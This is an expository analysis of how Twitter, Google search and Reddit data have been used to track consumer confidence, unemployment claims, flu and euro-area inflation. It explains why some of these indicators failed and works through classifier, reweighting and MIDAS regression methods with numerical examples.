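A survey can anchor a series of posts only if the posts and the survey answers keep moving together. Two early Twitter indicators seemed to show that posts could track standard statistics. One followed surveys of consumer confidence and the other followed initial claims for unemployment benefits, but by the end of 2014 both had diverged from those figures.

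### Tweets containing "jobs" and consumer confidence

O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, compared a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 with two surveys of how Americans felt about the economy. Gallup published its index daily, and the University of Michigan published its Index of Consumer Sentiment monthly. From the tweets containing the word "jobs", they calculated a sentiment ratio for each day:

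```
sentiment = ("jobs" tweets with a positive word) / ("jobs" tweets with a negative word)
```

The positive and negative words came from a ready-made list, which caused many errors. For example, the list includes the noun "will" as a positive word, so thousands of tweets containing the verb counted as positive. O'Connor and colleagues argued that such errors cancel out over many tweets. Their argument holds only while the errors stay the same on average, because otherwise a change in how people write can look like a change in their mood.

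The daily ratio was very volatile, and averaging it over several days smoothed it. Shifting it by a number of days tested whether tweets moved before the surveys did. The best correlation with Gallup's index was 0.72 with a 7-day window, 0.76 with 15 days and 0.79 with 30 days. For the Michigan index, the correlation reached 0.64 with a 30-day window that ended 50 days before the survey.

Similar words gave very different results. With a 15-day window and no lag, the correlation with Gallup's index was 0.73 for "jobs", 0.10 for "job" and 0.07 for "economy". O'Connor and colleagues read some of the matching tweets but could not work out why.

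They also tried to forecast Gallup's index a month ahead. The forecasts' correlation with the actual index was 0.775 using only tweets, 0.804 using only the index's own past, and 0.810 using both. Squaring the last two figures gives the share of variance explained, which rose from about 65% to 66% when tweets were added. Tweets therefore added almost nothing to a forecast based on the index's own past, even in the years when their correlation with the index looked strong.

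### How the link failed its checks

*Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* (Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the Michigan result almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.65. Some of the researchers had earlier found that the link lasted until 2011 and then disappeared, and they hoped to restore it. They used tweets up to June 2014.

Irrelevant tweets may have drowned out the relevant ones. Software sorted the "jobs" tweets by subject and classified about 27% as job advertisements, 12% as unrelated to work (many were about Steve Jobs), 28% as about someone's own job, and only 8% as about news or politics. If people's views of the economy had produced the original correlation, it should have been strongest in the last two groups. The table shows each group's correlation with the Michigan index, using the window and lag from 2010.

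| "Jobs" tweets | 2008–09 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| News and politics | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.61 |
| Own job | −0.23 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.23 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.24 |
| Job advertisements | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.59 | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
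| Unrelated to work | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.29 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0.16 |

In 2008–09, advertisements and tweets unrelated to work had much higher correlations with confidence than the tweets expected to track it. Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements might follow confidence because both depend on the number of vacancies. But when they changed the sentiment formula, the correlation for advertisements fell from 0.71 to −0.24. The correlation for all tweets was close to zero in 2010, high again in 2011, and close to zero in 2012, so the link did not fade gradually.

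Small changes to the method had large effects. When Conrad and colleagues replaced the ratio of positive to negative tweets with the difference between their numbers divided by the total number of tweets, the correlation for 2008–09 fell from 0.65 to 0.00. Two programs that score the sentiment of each tweet gave 0.54 and 0.18. The correlation tended to rise the further the tweets preceded the survey, and was highest at 100 days, the longest lag the researchers tried. Twitter users might react to events a few days before other people, but they are unlikely to react three months before.

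They also measured *co-movement*, the share of periods in which two series move in the same direction. A shared long-term trend can produce a high correlation between unrelated series, but it has much less effect on co-movement. Chance would give about 0.50, and the results for 2008–09 were 0.47 for daily changes and 0.52 for weekly ones. Monthly changes gave 0.70 if each month began on the 1st, but 0.61 if it began on the 2nd. There were only 23 monthly changes, so these results represent 16 and 14 matches. Chance alone would produce 16 or more matches about one time in twenty.

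A correlation of 0.65 over two years is less impressive than it sounds, because confidence and smoothed sentiment both change slowly. Suppose each monthly series has a correlation of 0.8 with its own value a month earlier (an invented figure). A standard approximation gives the number of independent observations that 24 months are worth:

```
24 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 5
```

Two unrelated series with five observations each typically have a correlation of about 0.4, positive or negative, even when no one has chosen the window and lag that make it strongest.

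Conrad and colleagues concluded that the original link was probably spurious, including the part that some of them had reproduced. In *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*, Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018) also found that the link varied a lot over time, but it seemed to appear when the economy was volatile, so it could still be useful in a crisis. The years 2008 and 2009 are weak evidence for such a link, though, because confidence fell and recovered only once, and any series with a dip at about the right time would have matched.

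### The University of Michigan's job loss index

In *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows*, Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues (2014) built a Social Media Job Loss Index to estimate initial claims for unemployment insurance. The index used 19.3 billion tweets, a tenth of all those posted between July 2011 and early November 2013. They chose initial claims because the official figures are weekly and accurate, which made them a good test of a method that might later measure things that lack good official figures.

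The researchers chose the phrases themselves, such as "laid off" and "lost my job", rather than letting software pick them. In earlier work, none of the 100 phrases most closely correlated with unemployment had any plausible connection to it. Their data contained about a billion four-word phrases and covered only 28 months, so many phrases were bound to track unemployment by chance. They then removed ambiguous phrases from their list. "Sacked" and "let go" were far too common to be mainly about employment, and "lost" followed by "work" mostly matched tweets from people whose computers had crashed. Tweets mentioning unemployment were about a third more common in weeks with an official jobs report, so they subtracted that effect.

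The index took four steps:

1. Count ten groups of phrases each week, per million tweets.
2. Combine the counts into their first *principal component*, the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation in all ten. It captured 43%.
3. Regress initial claims on this component. The fitted value for the latest week is the nowcast.
4. Repeat all of this every week with the new data.

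By November 2013, the regression estimated claims as 368,260 + 4,700 × component, so a component of −5 gave a nowcast of about 345,000. Antenucci and colleagues left out the other components because adding them didn't reduce the error. One was mostly a jump in mentions of "pink slip" in December 2012, which probably came from a footwear brand's advertising campaign of that name.

The index was then compared with the consensus forecast, using the regression from the section on surveys:

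```
claims − consensus = −9,410 + 0.72 × (index − consensus)
```

The coefficient of 0.72 has a standard error of 0.20, so the tweets contained information that forecasters had missed. The index explained 15% of the variance of the consensus forecast's error for the first published claims figure, and 19% for the figure as revised a week later. This is much better evidence than a correlation between two slow-moving series, but the gain is modest, since explaining 15–20% of the variance makes the typical error 8–11% smaller. The test also wasn't fully out-of-sample, because the index values for the first year came from a model fitted to that year, and the 0.72 was estimated from the same weeks it was used to explain.

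When the index and official claims disagreed, the index was sometimes more accurate. Claims dropped in September 2013 because California was updating its computers, but "our series was stable," said Matthew Shapiro, one of the index's creators, in the University of Michigan's *Twitter, Big Data, and Job Numbers*. However, the index also spiked in late 2011 when claims did not, and nobody found a fault in the official data that explained the difference.

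In August 2014, the economics blog Conversable Economist still described the index and claims as following similar patterns. But Conrad and colleagues report that the two had begun to diverge in the middle of that year and never returned to their earlier agreement, though they don't establish why.

Two other indexes that Antenucci and colleagues built the same way, from tweets about looking for work and tweets offering it, may offer a clue. Both fell between 2011 and 2013, like the job loss index. Yet the official rate of job openings rose from 2.4% in July 2011 to 2.8% in early 2012, and was still 2.8% in late 2013. Antenucci and colleagues suggested that their indexes measured something different. Tweets about work of any kind may also have been becoming a smaller share of all tweets. In that case, the job loss index would have fallen even if layoffs had stayed the same, and part of its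 match with falling claims would have been coincidence.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which started in 2008, similarly used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in the 2012–13 season it overestimated the peak and placed it three weeks too late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Parable of Google Flu* that at one point its estimate was more than double the official figure.

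In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) calculated the tool's errors for the country and ten regions. Converted to root mean squared errors, these were 2.4 percentage points in 2012–13 and 0.6 points over the other five seasons. The incomplete official figures available at the time had errors of about 0.4 points.

A common explanation was that alarming news about flu had led healthy people to search for it. Lazer and colleagues thought this could be only part of the explanation, because the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, and the model had worked during earlier flu scares. They considered changes to Google's search engine a likelier cause. In 2011 Google had started suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms. Both changes could increase searches about flu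 even if the number of cases stayed the same.

The first version of the model was also prone to chance matches. Google had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points, and had to remove terms about high school basketball, which, like flu, has a winter season.

### Three causes of failure and how to tell them apart

An indicator can stop working for three reasons. The original correlation may have been due to chance. The link may have been real until the platform or its users changed, as when Google began suggesting searches. Or people may have started using the same words to mean something else, as when "pink slip" became a slogan. The table shows what an analyst would expect to find in each case.

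| Test | Chance correlation | Change in platform or users | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis with unrelated words | They match about as well as the relevant words | They match worse at first, and their frequency may shift when the link breaks | They match worse at first, and their frequency does not shift |
| Follow the same accounts throughout | No lasting link | The link survives if only the mix of users changed | The link weakens |
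| Have people label posts from before and after the break | No consistent difference | Genuine reports may become more or less common on the platform | A different share of the matching posts are genuine reports |

Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021), in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, tested whether tweets containing unrelated words could track public opinion as closely as relevant tweets. They first compared the sentiment of tweets containing "Trump" with the president's approval rating, trying windows of up to 45 days and lags of up to 30 days either way. The best correlation was 0.52. They then did the same for 497 ordinary words and symbols, and 4.6% of these, including "wanted" and "enough", did better. The 0.52 correlation therefore only just passes the usual 5% threshold for significance, although it would look respectable on its own. The comparison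 is fair because every word was tested with the same windows and lags, and only its best result was used. Ferg and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in which messages containing the words for "the" and "a" tracked consumer confidence as closely as messages about the economy did.

They suggest following a fixed set of accounts, because the people who use a given word can change from month to month. Tweets from their panel of 4,189 politically active users showed a political signal around the 2016 election. A panel can rule out changes in who posts, but not changes to the platform's software that affect how the same people behave. To look for such effects, an analyst could compare several platforms or check whether a break in the indicator coincides with a known software change.

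Labelling posts is the most direct test for changes in meaning. Suppose "got fired" appears in 30 tweets per million both before and after a break, but the share describing a real dismissal falls from 60% to 40%. Real reports have then fallen from 18 to 12 per million. Labelling 500 posts from each period would be enough to detect this 20-point drop, since chance would typically move the difference by only about 3 points. Later classifiers, such as the neural network in *Measuring Job Loss during the Pandemic Recession in Real Time* (Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues, 2023), identify tweets about job loss instead of counting phrases, but their accuracy can also change over time.

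Most of the evidence suggests that the "jobs" tweets matched the surveys by chance. A change in Twitter's users seems a weaker explanation for why the match ended. The volume of tweets grew fifty-fold in 2008 and 2009, and O'Connor and colleagues warned that the users had probably changed. But Pasek and colleagues found that the match did not depend on how closely Twitter users resembled the population. A change in users also wouldn't explain why irrelevant tweets matched the surveys so well from the start.

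The Michigan index's failure is harder to explain. Its creators chose the phrases for their meaning, and the index helped to explain errors in the consensus forecast, so chance is less likely to explain all of its early success. Without labelled tweets or a panel covering 2013 to 2015, we cannot tell whether the index later failed because different people were tweeting or because the phrases changed in meaning. Google Flu Trends probably suffered from chance matches at first and from changes to the search engine later.

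### Whether regular re-estimation helps

Antenucci and colleagues anticipated that changes in how people use social media could make the link between tweets and unemployment claims unstable. They proposed re-estimating the model every week as one way to deal with this, but the index still diverged from claims.

Part of the problem may have been that each update used all the data since July 2011. If the link changed in mid-2014, there were about 155 weeks of older data by then, so half a year later the new weeks made up only 14% of the sample. A model that used only the latest year would have adapted faster. Antenucci and colleagues had tried this and got similar results, but the link still held then, so the comparison couldn't show how well either version would work after the link changed.

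Updating faster doesn't help when a correlation is due to chance. Suppose an analyst decides each January whether to trust the "jobs" tweets, based on the previous year's correlation in the table. The correlation is 0.66 in 2009, so the analyst trusts the tweets for 2010, when it falls to −0.03. The analyst then drops them for 2011, when it rises to 0.54, and trusts them again for 2012, when it falls to 0.02.

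Google re-estimated its flu model in 2009, 2013 and 2014. The 2009 update did better in the second wave of the pandemic but failed in 2012–13. Kandula and Shaman found that the final version was not markedly better than earlier ones, and Google ended the service in 2015.

A different kind of update worked better. Each week, the correction compared Google's recent estimates with the latest official figures and adjusted the new estimate accordingly. This made the typical error about 25% smaller overall and 55% smaller in 2012–13 (mean squared error fell by 44% and 80%, respectively). The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the incomplete official figures, so the searches contained useful information.

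This kind of correction needs a reliable official figure every week or so. The New York Fed asks about AI-related layoffs only once a year, so collecting ten new readings to re-estimate a model would take ten years. In that time, the platform, its users and the way they talk about AI could all change several times. An analyst could label new samples of posts and follow a fixed panel of accounts every month, because neither requires an official figure.

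## Counting people who say they lost their job

Besides checking an indicator, labelled posts can train software to recognise that someone is out of work, however that person phrases it. Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, trained such a classifier, JoblessBERT, and used it to forecast initial claims, the same target as the Michigan index. They applied it to the tweets of 31.5 million Twitter users with a US location in their profile, and tested the forecasts on every week from 2020 to 2022. Adding the tweets to a model that already used past claims and the consensus forecast cut its errors by 54.3% on average, although much of the reduction probably comes from a few weeks in spring 2020.

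### Training a classifier on rare tweets

Tonneau, Adjodah and colleagues (2022), who developed the training method, report in *Multilingual Detection of Personal Employment Status on Twitter* that only about one tweet in 10,000 reveals its author's employment status. Someone labelling randomly chosen tweets would have to read about ten million to find a thousand examples. Searching for set phrases is much faster, but it finds only the people who use those phrases.

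*Active learning* gets around this by letting the model's own scores determine which tweets people label next. JoblessBERT's training had four steps:

1. Lee and colleagues collected tweets containing job-related words, such as "laid off", and paid crowdworkers to label 4,506 of them by whether the author was unemployed.
2. They used the labels to fine-tune BERT, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. The fine-tuned model gives each tweet a score between 0 and 1.
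3. They scored unlabelled tweets. Crowdworkers then labelled some of the highest-scoring ones, which exposes the model's mistakes, and some containing word patterns that were unusually common among high scorers, which leads it to new phrasings.
4. They retrained the model and repeated the cycle, 13 times in all, which added 4,332 labelled tweets.

In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, the first round raised average precision for English tweets by unemployed people from 0.14 to 0.83. Average precision measures how well a model ranks genuine disclosures above other tweets. Tweets by people who had lost a job within the past month were the hardest to identify, partly because a tweet may not make clear when the loss happened.

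JoblessBERT avoids this difficulty by identifying people who are out of work now, but a count of those people matches initial claims less closely. Someone who tweets "I need a job" every week for three months counts in the index every week but typically files one initial claim.

The classifier separates personal reports from remarks about the news. In the *Supplementary Information for Can Social Media Reliably Estimate Unemployment?*, Lee, Tonneau and colleagues report scores of 0.99 for "I am unemployed", 0.23 for "My brother doesn't have a job", and 0.01 for "crazy how high the unemployment rate is".

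A classifier's *precision* is the share of the tweets it flags that are genuine reports of job loss, and its *recall* is the share of all genuine reports that it flags. At the same precision of about 93%, JoblessBERT had a recall of 76.5%, compared with 29.3% for a list of 75 phrases such as "I just lost my job". The additional tweets it found included slang and misspellings that people would be unlikely to put on a list.

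These figures come from a sample of 3,546 tweets. The sample can't be random, because with one disclosure in every 10,000 tweets, a random sample of that size would probably contain none. At that rate, JoblessBERT could keep its 93% precision on ordinary Twitter only if it wrongly flagged no more than about six tweets in a million.

Another result suggests that the sample is unlike ordinary Twitter. Lee and colleagues report that JoblessBERT identified nearly 13 times as many unemployed users as the phrase list, but its higher recall in the sample would account for only 2.6 times as many tweets. Either the phrase list misses far more on ordinary Twitter than it did in the sample, or JoblessBERT produces more false positives there.

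### From flagged tweets to an index

The index is a share of users, which Lee and colleagues recalculate every day:

```
index = users who disclosed unemployment in the last 7 days / users who tweeted in the last 7 days
```

Someone who posts about unemployment ten times in a week counts once in the index. Dividing by the number of active users keeps the index from rising just because Twitter is growing.

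Twitter's users are younger than the workforce, and *post-stratification* corrects for this by reweighting the sample to match the population's mix of age, sex and region. Lee and colleagues split users into 408 groups, using four age brackets, two genders and 51 areas (the states and Washington, D.C.). They then weight each group's disclosure rate by the size of its labour force:

```
adjusted index = Σ Lₖ × (Uₖ / Nₖ) / Σ Lₖ
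```

For group k, Uₖ is the number of users who disclosed unemployment, Nₖ is the number of active users and Lₖ is the number of people in the labour force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people under 30 make up 25% of the labour force, and that 2% of the younger users and 1% of the older ones disclose unemployment. Between two weeks, the share of younger users rises from 70% to 80%:

| | Active users under 30 | Active users 30 and over | Disclosures | Raw index | Adjusted index |
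|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 700 | 300 | 14 + 3 | 1.7% | 1.25% |
| Week 2 | 800 | 200 | 16 + 2 | 1.8% | 1.25% |

The raw index rises even though neither group has changed. The adjusted index is 1.25% in both weeks (0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 1%).

The correction depends on knowing how old each user is. Lee and colleagues had to infer age and gender from profile pictures and other profile details. In earlier tests, the software they used scored 91% for gender but only 52% for age bracket. For users without a profile picture, they drew an age and gender at random from those of other users.

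Errors like these can undo the adjustment. If the software misclassified 30% of each age group in the example, the adjusted index would be 1.59% in the first week and 1.70% in the second. It would rise as much as the raw index, again with no change in either group.

Even so, the adjustment improved the real forecasts, and the classifier's sample was fairly representative by region. A line fitted to each state's share of unemployed users against its share of unemployed people would have a slope of 1 if the shares matched. The slope was 0.86 for JoblessBERT and 0.38 for the phrase list. The match was worse by age, with both methods finding too many unemployed people under 20.

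### Who chooses to post

Like ADP's weights, post-stratification can't correct for differences within a group, such as who chooses to post. The index is roughly the unemployment rate multiplied by the share of unemployed people who say so online. If 5% of users are unemployed and 25% of them post about it, the index is 1.25%. If the share who post rises to 30%, the index rises to 1.5% with no additional job losses and no change in the weights.

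People could easily become more willing to post about losing a job in a crisis, when it carries less stigma because so many others have lost theirs. Lee and colleagues note that well-publicised layoffs at technology companies probably led more people to disclose unemployment during their study period. They can't measure this effect because they see users' posts but not whether those users had a job. An analyst could estimate it by regularly asking a sample of users whether they are unemployed and whether they have posted about it.

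The 408 groups also don't account for occupation. *280 Characters to Employment*, by Sobol, Tonneau and colleagues, cites an early study which found that Twitter overrepresented artists, designers and writers, and underrepresented people in manufacturing and transport. Layoffs among designers would then raise the index more than equally large layoffs among warehouse workers. This bias would matter particularly for an index of AI's effects, which are likely to differ between occupations.

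### Forecasting unemployment claims

The forecasting model is a regression that adds the index to the information forecasters already have. In simplified form:

```
claimsₜ = c + Σ θᵢ·indexᵢ + γ·consensusₜ + Σ βⱼ·claimsₜ₋ⱼ
```

The first sum covers the latest seven daily values of the index. Each value is based on a week of tweets, so the seven together span 13 days. The baseline model leaves out the index. Lee and colleagues estimated both models on 208 weeks of data, from 2016 to 2019, and then re-estimated them every week on the latest four years.

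The baseline's RMSFE was 0.67 times the standard deviation of claims ten days before the end of the week being forecast. It fell to 0.46 three days before the week ended, when the previous week's claims came out, and to 0.43 a day later, when the consensus forecast was added. With JoblessBERT's index, the model was about as accurate ten days before the end of the week as the baseline was on the last day. The tweets used for that early forecast were all posted before the week began, so they must contain information about claims that people had yet to file.

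The table shows the average reduction in the baseline's error over the two weeks before each release.

| Index added to the baseline | Without reweighting | With post-stratification |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 29.1% | 28.5% |
| JoblessBERT | 38.6% | 54.3% |

Reweighting helped JoblessBERT more than switching from phrases to a classifier did, but it did not help the phrase list. This may be because the phrases match so few users that many of the 408 groups contain hardly any disclosures, which makes their rates too noisy to benefit from better weights.

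Google searches might provide the same information as tweets. *Blending search queries with social media data to improve forecasts* (2021) found that adding tweets to a search-based model improved most forecasts of claims, but not the estimate for the current week. That model counted tweets containing "unemployed", "unemployment" or "unemployment rate", many of which are comments on the news. When Lee and colleagues added searches to their baseline, JoblessBERT still made the forecasts more accurate, by 28.4% at state level.

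No consensus forecast exists for individual states and cities, so JoblessBERT was compared there with an easier benchmark, a model using past claims. JoblessBERT's errors were 36.2% lower for states and 23.0% lower for cities. State-level tweets can also reveal mistakes in the official data. In May 2020, Connecticut's reported claims jumped from 36,148 to 298,680 in one week. JoblessBERT's index showed no such jump, and a week later the state corrected the figure to 30,046.

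### How much the spring of 2020 contributes

In the week to 21 March 2020, claims rose from about 252,000 to 2.9 million. The table gives the supplement's forecasts for that week, in millions.

| Date of forecast | Baseline (past claims and consensus) | With phrase list | With JoblessBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March, two days before the week ended | 0.33 | 2.32 | 2.66 |
| 25 March, the day before the release | 0.33 | 2.52 | 2.80 |

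The baseline's forecast on 20 March was 327,200. JoblessBERT's forecast that day came six days before the official figure. It also came a week before Congress passed the CARES Act, the main relief law, according to the timeline in Cajner, Feiveson and colleagues (2023), *Lessons Learned from the Use of Nontraditional Data during COVID-19*. The phrase list had already captured most of the surge, so even a simple count would have given a clear warning.

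The comparison for 25 March is less fair. By then the tweet-based models had five more days of tweets, while the baseline still used the previous Friday's consensus, even though professional forecasters can revise their estimates until the release.

A single miss this large greatly raises an RMSFE. If both models had been perfect in the other 155 weeks of the test, the 20 March forecasts alone would give the baseline an RMSFE of 206,000 claims (2.57 million divided by √156) and JoblessBERT one of 19,000, a 91% reduction in error from that one week. The actual average reduction of 54.3% includes many other weeks, but it doesn't show how much tweets help in an ordinary month.

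Results for each year would be more informative, but Lee and colleagues plot them as bars without printing the values. JoblessBERT had the smallest errors in all three years, and every model did best in 2020. The chart must measure each year's errors relative to how much claims varied that year. If it measured them in numbers of claims, the baseline couldn't have done best in 2020, because it missed one week of that year by 2.57 million and claims were much less volatile afterwards. JoblessBERT's lead in 2021 and 2022 is therefore evidence that tweets also help in calmer times, though its size in numbers of claims is unknown.

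Those two years are also better evidence because JoblessBERT was trained on tweets posted before December 2020, which crowdworkers labelled between January and July 2021. For 2020, it could have learned the pandemic's vocabulary from the same year it was tested on, and no one could have run it in March 2020. This can't explain most of the result for that week, since the phrase list needed no labelled tweets and still gave a forecast of 2.32 million. But the forecast of 2.66 million was reconstructed later, like the New York Fed's results for 2020.

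Lee and colleagues also let the model's coefficients differ between ordinary times and the period from late February to the end of May 2020. They used this only in forecasts made after May, so it didn't help forecast the March surge. But as with the New York Fed's COVID factor, a forecaster in June 2020 couldn't have been sure that the exceptional period was over.

### An index for 2016 to 2019 from old tweets

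The article dates its tweets from January 2020 to December 2022, but the forecasting model needs an index that starts in 2016. According to the supplement, the dataset starts early enough, with 15.7 billion tweets posted between January 2009 and December 2022. Sobol and colleagues, a team that includes all five people who wrote the unemployment study, describe how they collected such a history. They found US users in a random 10% sample of tweets from 2010 to 2019, downloaded those users' past tweets, and kept collecting new ones until the end of 2022.

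An index built this way isn't a true vintage, because it lacks tweets and accounts that people deleted before the download. Someone who tweets about being fired may well delete the tweet when applying for a new job. Suppose users had deleted 20% of the disclosures from 2016 to 2019 but almost none of the recent ones. The old index would be 20% too low, so the regression would link each point of the index to 25% too many claims, and its predictions would move too much in response to new tweets. Nobody knows how large this effect was. A live index could avoid the problem by saving each day's count that day.

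### The Federal Reserve Board's indicator

Even a perfect forecast of unemployment claims may be a poor measure of job losses. Cajner and colleagues point out that claims overstated the fall in employment during the pandemic recession, so a model that forecast claims well would have overstated it too.

Aizenman and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, used a neural network to build their own daily Twitter indicator and tested it differently. They combined it with weekly claims to predict how many people entered or left unemployment each month in official statistics. Adding the tweets made the predictions more accurate than using claims alone. The indicator also continued to track job loss well during the pandemic recession, when claims were an imperfect guide.

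Lee and colleagues found that tweets can predict unemployment claims before the official figure comes out, while the Board's economists found that tweets contain information about unemployment that claims lack even after they are published. The second finding is more relevant to measuring what claims don't capture, such as lost work among freelancers, who usually can't claim unemployment insurance. But both results depend heavily on the pandemic, when almost any measure of job loss would have jumped.

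Besides claims, the Board had weekly payroll records from ADP with a lag of about a week. By the end of March 2020 these records showed employment falling sharply, and they later indicated a loss of 18 million jobs by 4 April. The official payroll report didn't show the collapse until early May. Policymakers with access to such records would need tweets less, though the regular ADP series was available only within the Federal Reserve System.

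### Losing access to the tweets

Lee and colleagues report that Twitter, now X, has restricted access to its data much more since 2023, which makes it less feasible to update JoblessBERT's index in real time. The platform's users and moderation have also changed, so a classifier and weights from 2022 might no longer work even with full access. They present the study as a proof of concept, and suggest that platforms could share anonymised signals with statistical agencies or that the European Union's Digital Services Act might restore access for researchers.

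A smaller sample would produce less accurate forecasts unless researchers chose its users carefully. When Lee and colleagues removed half of the users at random, the error of the JoblessBERT forecasts rose by 44.3%. That would shrink the improvement over the baseline from 54% to about 34%. If chance variation in the sample were the only source of error, halving the sample would raise the error by 41%, so the index's accuracy seems to have depended on having millions of users. Keeping the half most likely to disclose unemployment raised the error by only 13.1%, but identifying those users requires data on everyone's past behaviour.

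Moving to another platform, such as Bluesky or TikTok, would require new labels and new estimates of who its users are. The forecasting model also needs four years of data, so a platform with usable data only from 2024 couldn't supply enough until 2028.

Company filings are a text source that no platform can withdraw. US listed companies report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission on a public form called an 8-K. *Tracking Real Time Layoffs with SEC Filings* (Crane, Green and colleagues, 2024) used these forms to count layoff announcements and the workers affected. The filings sometimes appear before the advance notices of mass layoffs that US law requires, and preliminary tests suggest they help with forecasting. They cover only listed companies, so they miss most small employers. But they give the number of jobs an employer plans to cut, which tweets and the Census Bureau's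 survey answers on AI cannot provide.

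## Reddit posts and euro-area inflation and unemployment

JoblessBERT counts people who report their own unemployment. Inflation can't be tracked by counting the people it affects, because rising prices affect everyone, but people do share news about prices and argue about where they are heading. *Nowcasting the euro area with social interaction* (Boss, Longo and Onorante, 2026) uses such discussions on Reddit, a site made up of topic-based forums, to nowcast euro-area inflation and unemployment. Its best inflation indicator had an RMSFE 28% lower than a simple benchmark's, and its best unemployment indicator had one 17% lower. The three economists, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, picked both indicators from 120 candidates after seeing how each had performed. This selection matters little for the inflation result but a good deal for the unemployment result.

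### From discussion threads to a daily index

The posts come from r/europe, Reddit's largest forum for European news. Between 2012 and 2023 its users made 759,179 submissions (the posts that open a thread) and 25 million comments. Boss and colleagues turned them into an index in five steps:

1. Keep the submissions that contain a keyword. The inflation keywords are "inflation", "deflation", "hyperinflation" and "price", which left 4,825 submissions. The unemployment keywords are "unemployment", "employment", "unemployed" and "job", which left 1,934.
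2. Have Llama 3, a language model from Meta, label each submission UP, DOWN or NEUTRAL, depending on whether it points to higher or lower inflation (or unemployment) in the future.
3. Label the comments in the same way and count them as votes. With UP as 1, DOWN as −1 and NEUTRAL as 0, the thread's score is the average of the submission's label and the comments' labels. The thread becomes UP if the score is above a threshold, DOWN if it is below minus the threshold, and NEUTRAL otherwise.
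4. Add up the labels of all the threads that began on the same day. A day with no submissions gets a zero.
5. Average the daily totals over a window of between 30 and 365 days.

One thread opened with the headline "Eurozone unemployment rate hits record low", which Llama 3 labelled NEUTRAL because it describes the present. Of the five comments, two pointed to higher unemployment, one pointed to lower unemployment and two were neutral, so the thread's score was (0 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 0) / 6, or 0.17. The thread is therefore labelled UP with a threshold of 0.1, but NEUTRAL with the threshold of 0.3 used in the best unemployment series.

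In the best-performing series, comments changed the label of 11% of inflation submissions and 15% of unemployment submissions. They rarely reversed a label. Of the 527 changes for inflation, only ten were between UP and DOWN, and the rest were to or from NEUTRAL.

Boss and colleagues labelled a tenth of the submissions by hand to check the model's labels. Llama 3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.71 for inflation and 0.75 for unemployment. Two word lists made for economic texts scored between 0.29 and 0.34, roughly what random labels would score if the three answers were equally common. The check covered only submissions, so it is unknown how accurate the labels are for comments, which contain more slang and sarcasm than headlines do. Smaller models may also be able to label posts, and *Learning Inflation Narratives from Reddit* (2026) uses them to build a monthly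 inflation score.

The index has a value for every day, but each value is based on little data. The forum produced about 1.1 inflation submissions and 0.4 unemployment submissions a day. If they arrived at random, a third of all days would have no inflation submission and almost two-thirds would have no unemployment submission. A 90-day average of the unemployment index uses only about 40 threads. Posts about AI and jobs would be rarer still. If 5% of the unemployment submissions had mentioned AI (a made-up share for illustration), there would have been one every six or seven weeks.

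Few of these submissions describe personal experience. Only 17% of those on inflation and 14% of those on unemployment include text that the user wrote, and most of the others are links to news or data. Boss and colleagues acknowledge that an index of submissions alone mainly captures which news the forum's users chose to share. An earlier version of the study, Boss, Longo and Onorante (2025), *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data*, reports a correlation of −0.78 between the Reddit inflation index and an index of newspaper sentiment about inflation. (The sign is presumably negative because rising prices make for gloomier articles.)

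The daily total is also a sum and not a share of active users, as JoblessBERT's index is, so it grows with the forum.

### How a MIDAS regression uses daily data

A bridge equation averages an indicator over the whole period, so the first week counts as much as the last. A *MIDAS regression* (short for mixed-data sampling) estimates how much weight each day should get. The version in the Reddit study is, in simplified form:

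```
yₜ = c + ρ·yₜ₋₁ + β · Σ wᵢ·xₜ,ᵢ + error

wᵢ = exp(γ₁·i + γ₂·i²) / Σⱼ exp(γ₁·j + γ₂·j²)
```

Here yₜ is inflation in month t, yₜ₋₁ is inflation in the month before, and xₜ,ᵢ is the Reddit index i days before the end of month t. The weights wᵢ, known as exponential Almon weights, add up to 1, and two numbers, γ₁ and γ₂, determine all of them. Without this restriction, a month of daily values would need about 30 separate coefficients, and the first nowcast in the study used only 72 months of data.

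Suppose the regression uses 30 days and estimates γ₁ = −0.1 and γ₂ = 0, so the weights fall as exp(−0.1 × days before the end of the month). The last day of the month then gets 10% of the weight, the first day 0.6%, and the last week 53%, compared with 23% if all days counted equally. If the index was 1 for 23 days and 2 in the last week, its weighted average is 1.53 instead of 1.23. With c = 0, ρ = 1, β = 0.2 and inflation of 4.0% last month, the nowcast is 4.31%, compared with 4.25% under equal weights.

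Smoothing the index beforehand undoes much of this, because even a MIDAS regression that puts all its weight on the last day of the month will then be using mostly old posts. When x is a 60-day average, the latest week supplies only 12% of its value on that day. With a 365-day average, it supplies 2%.

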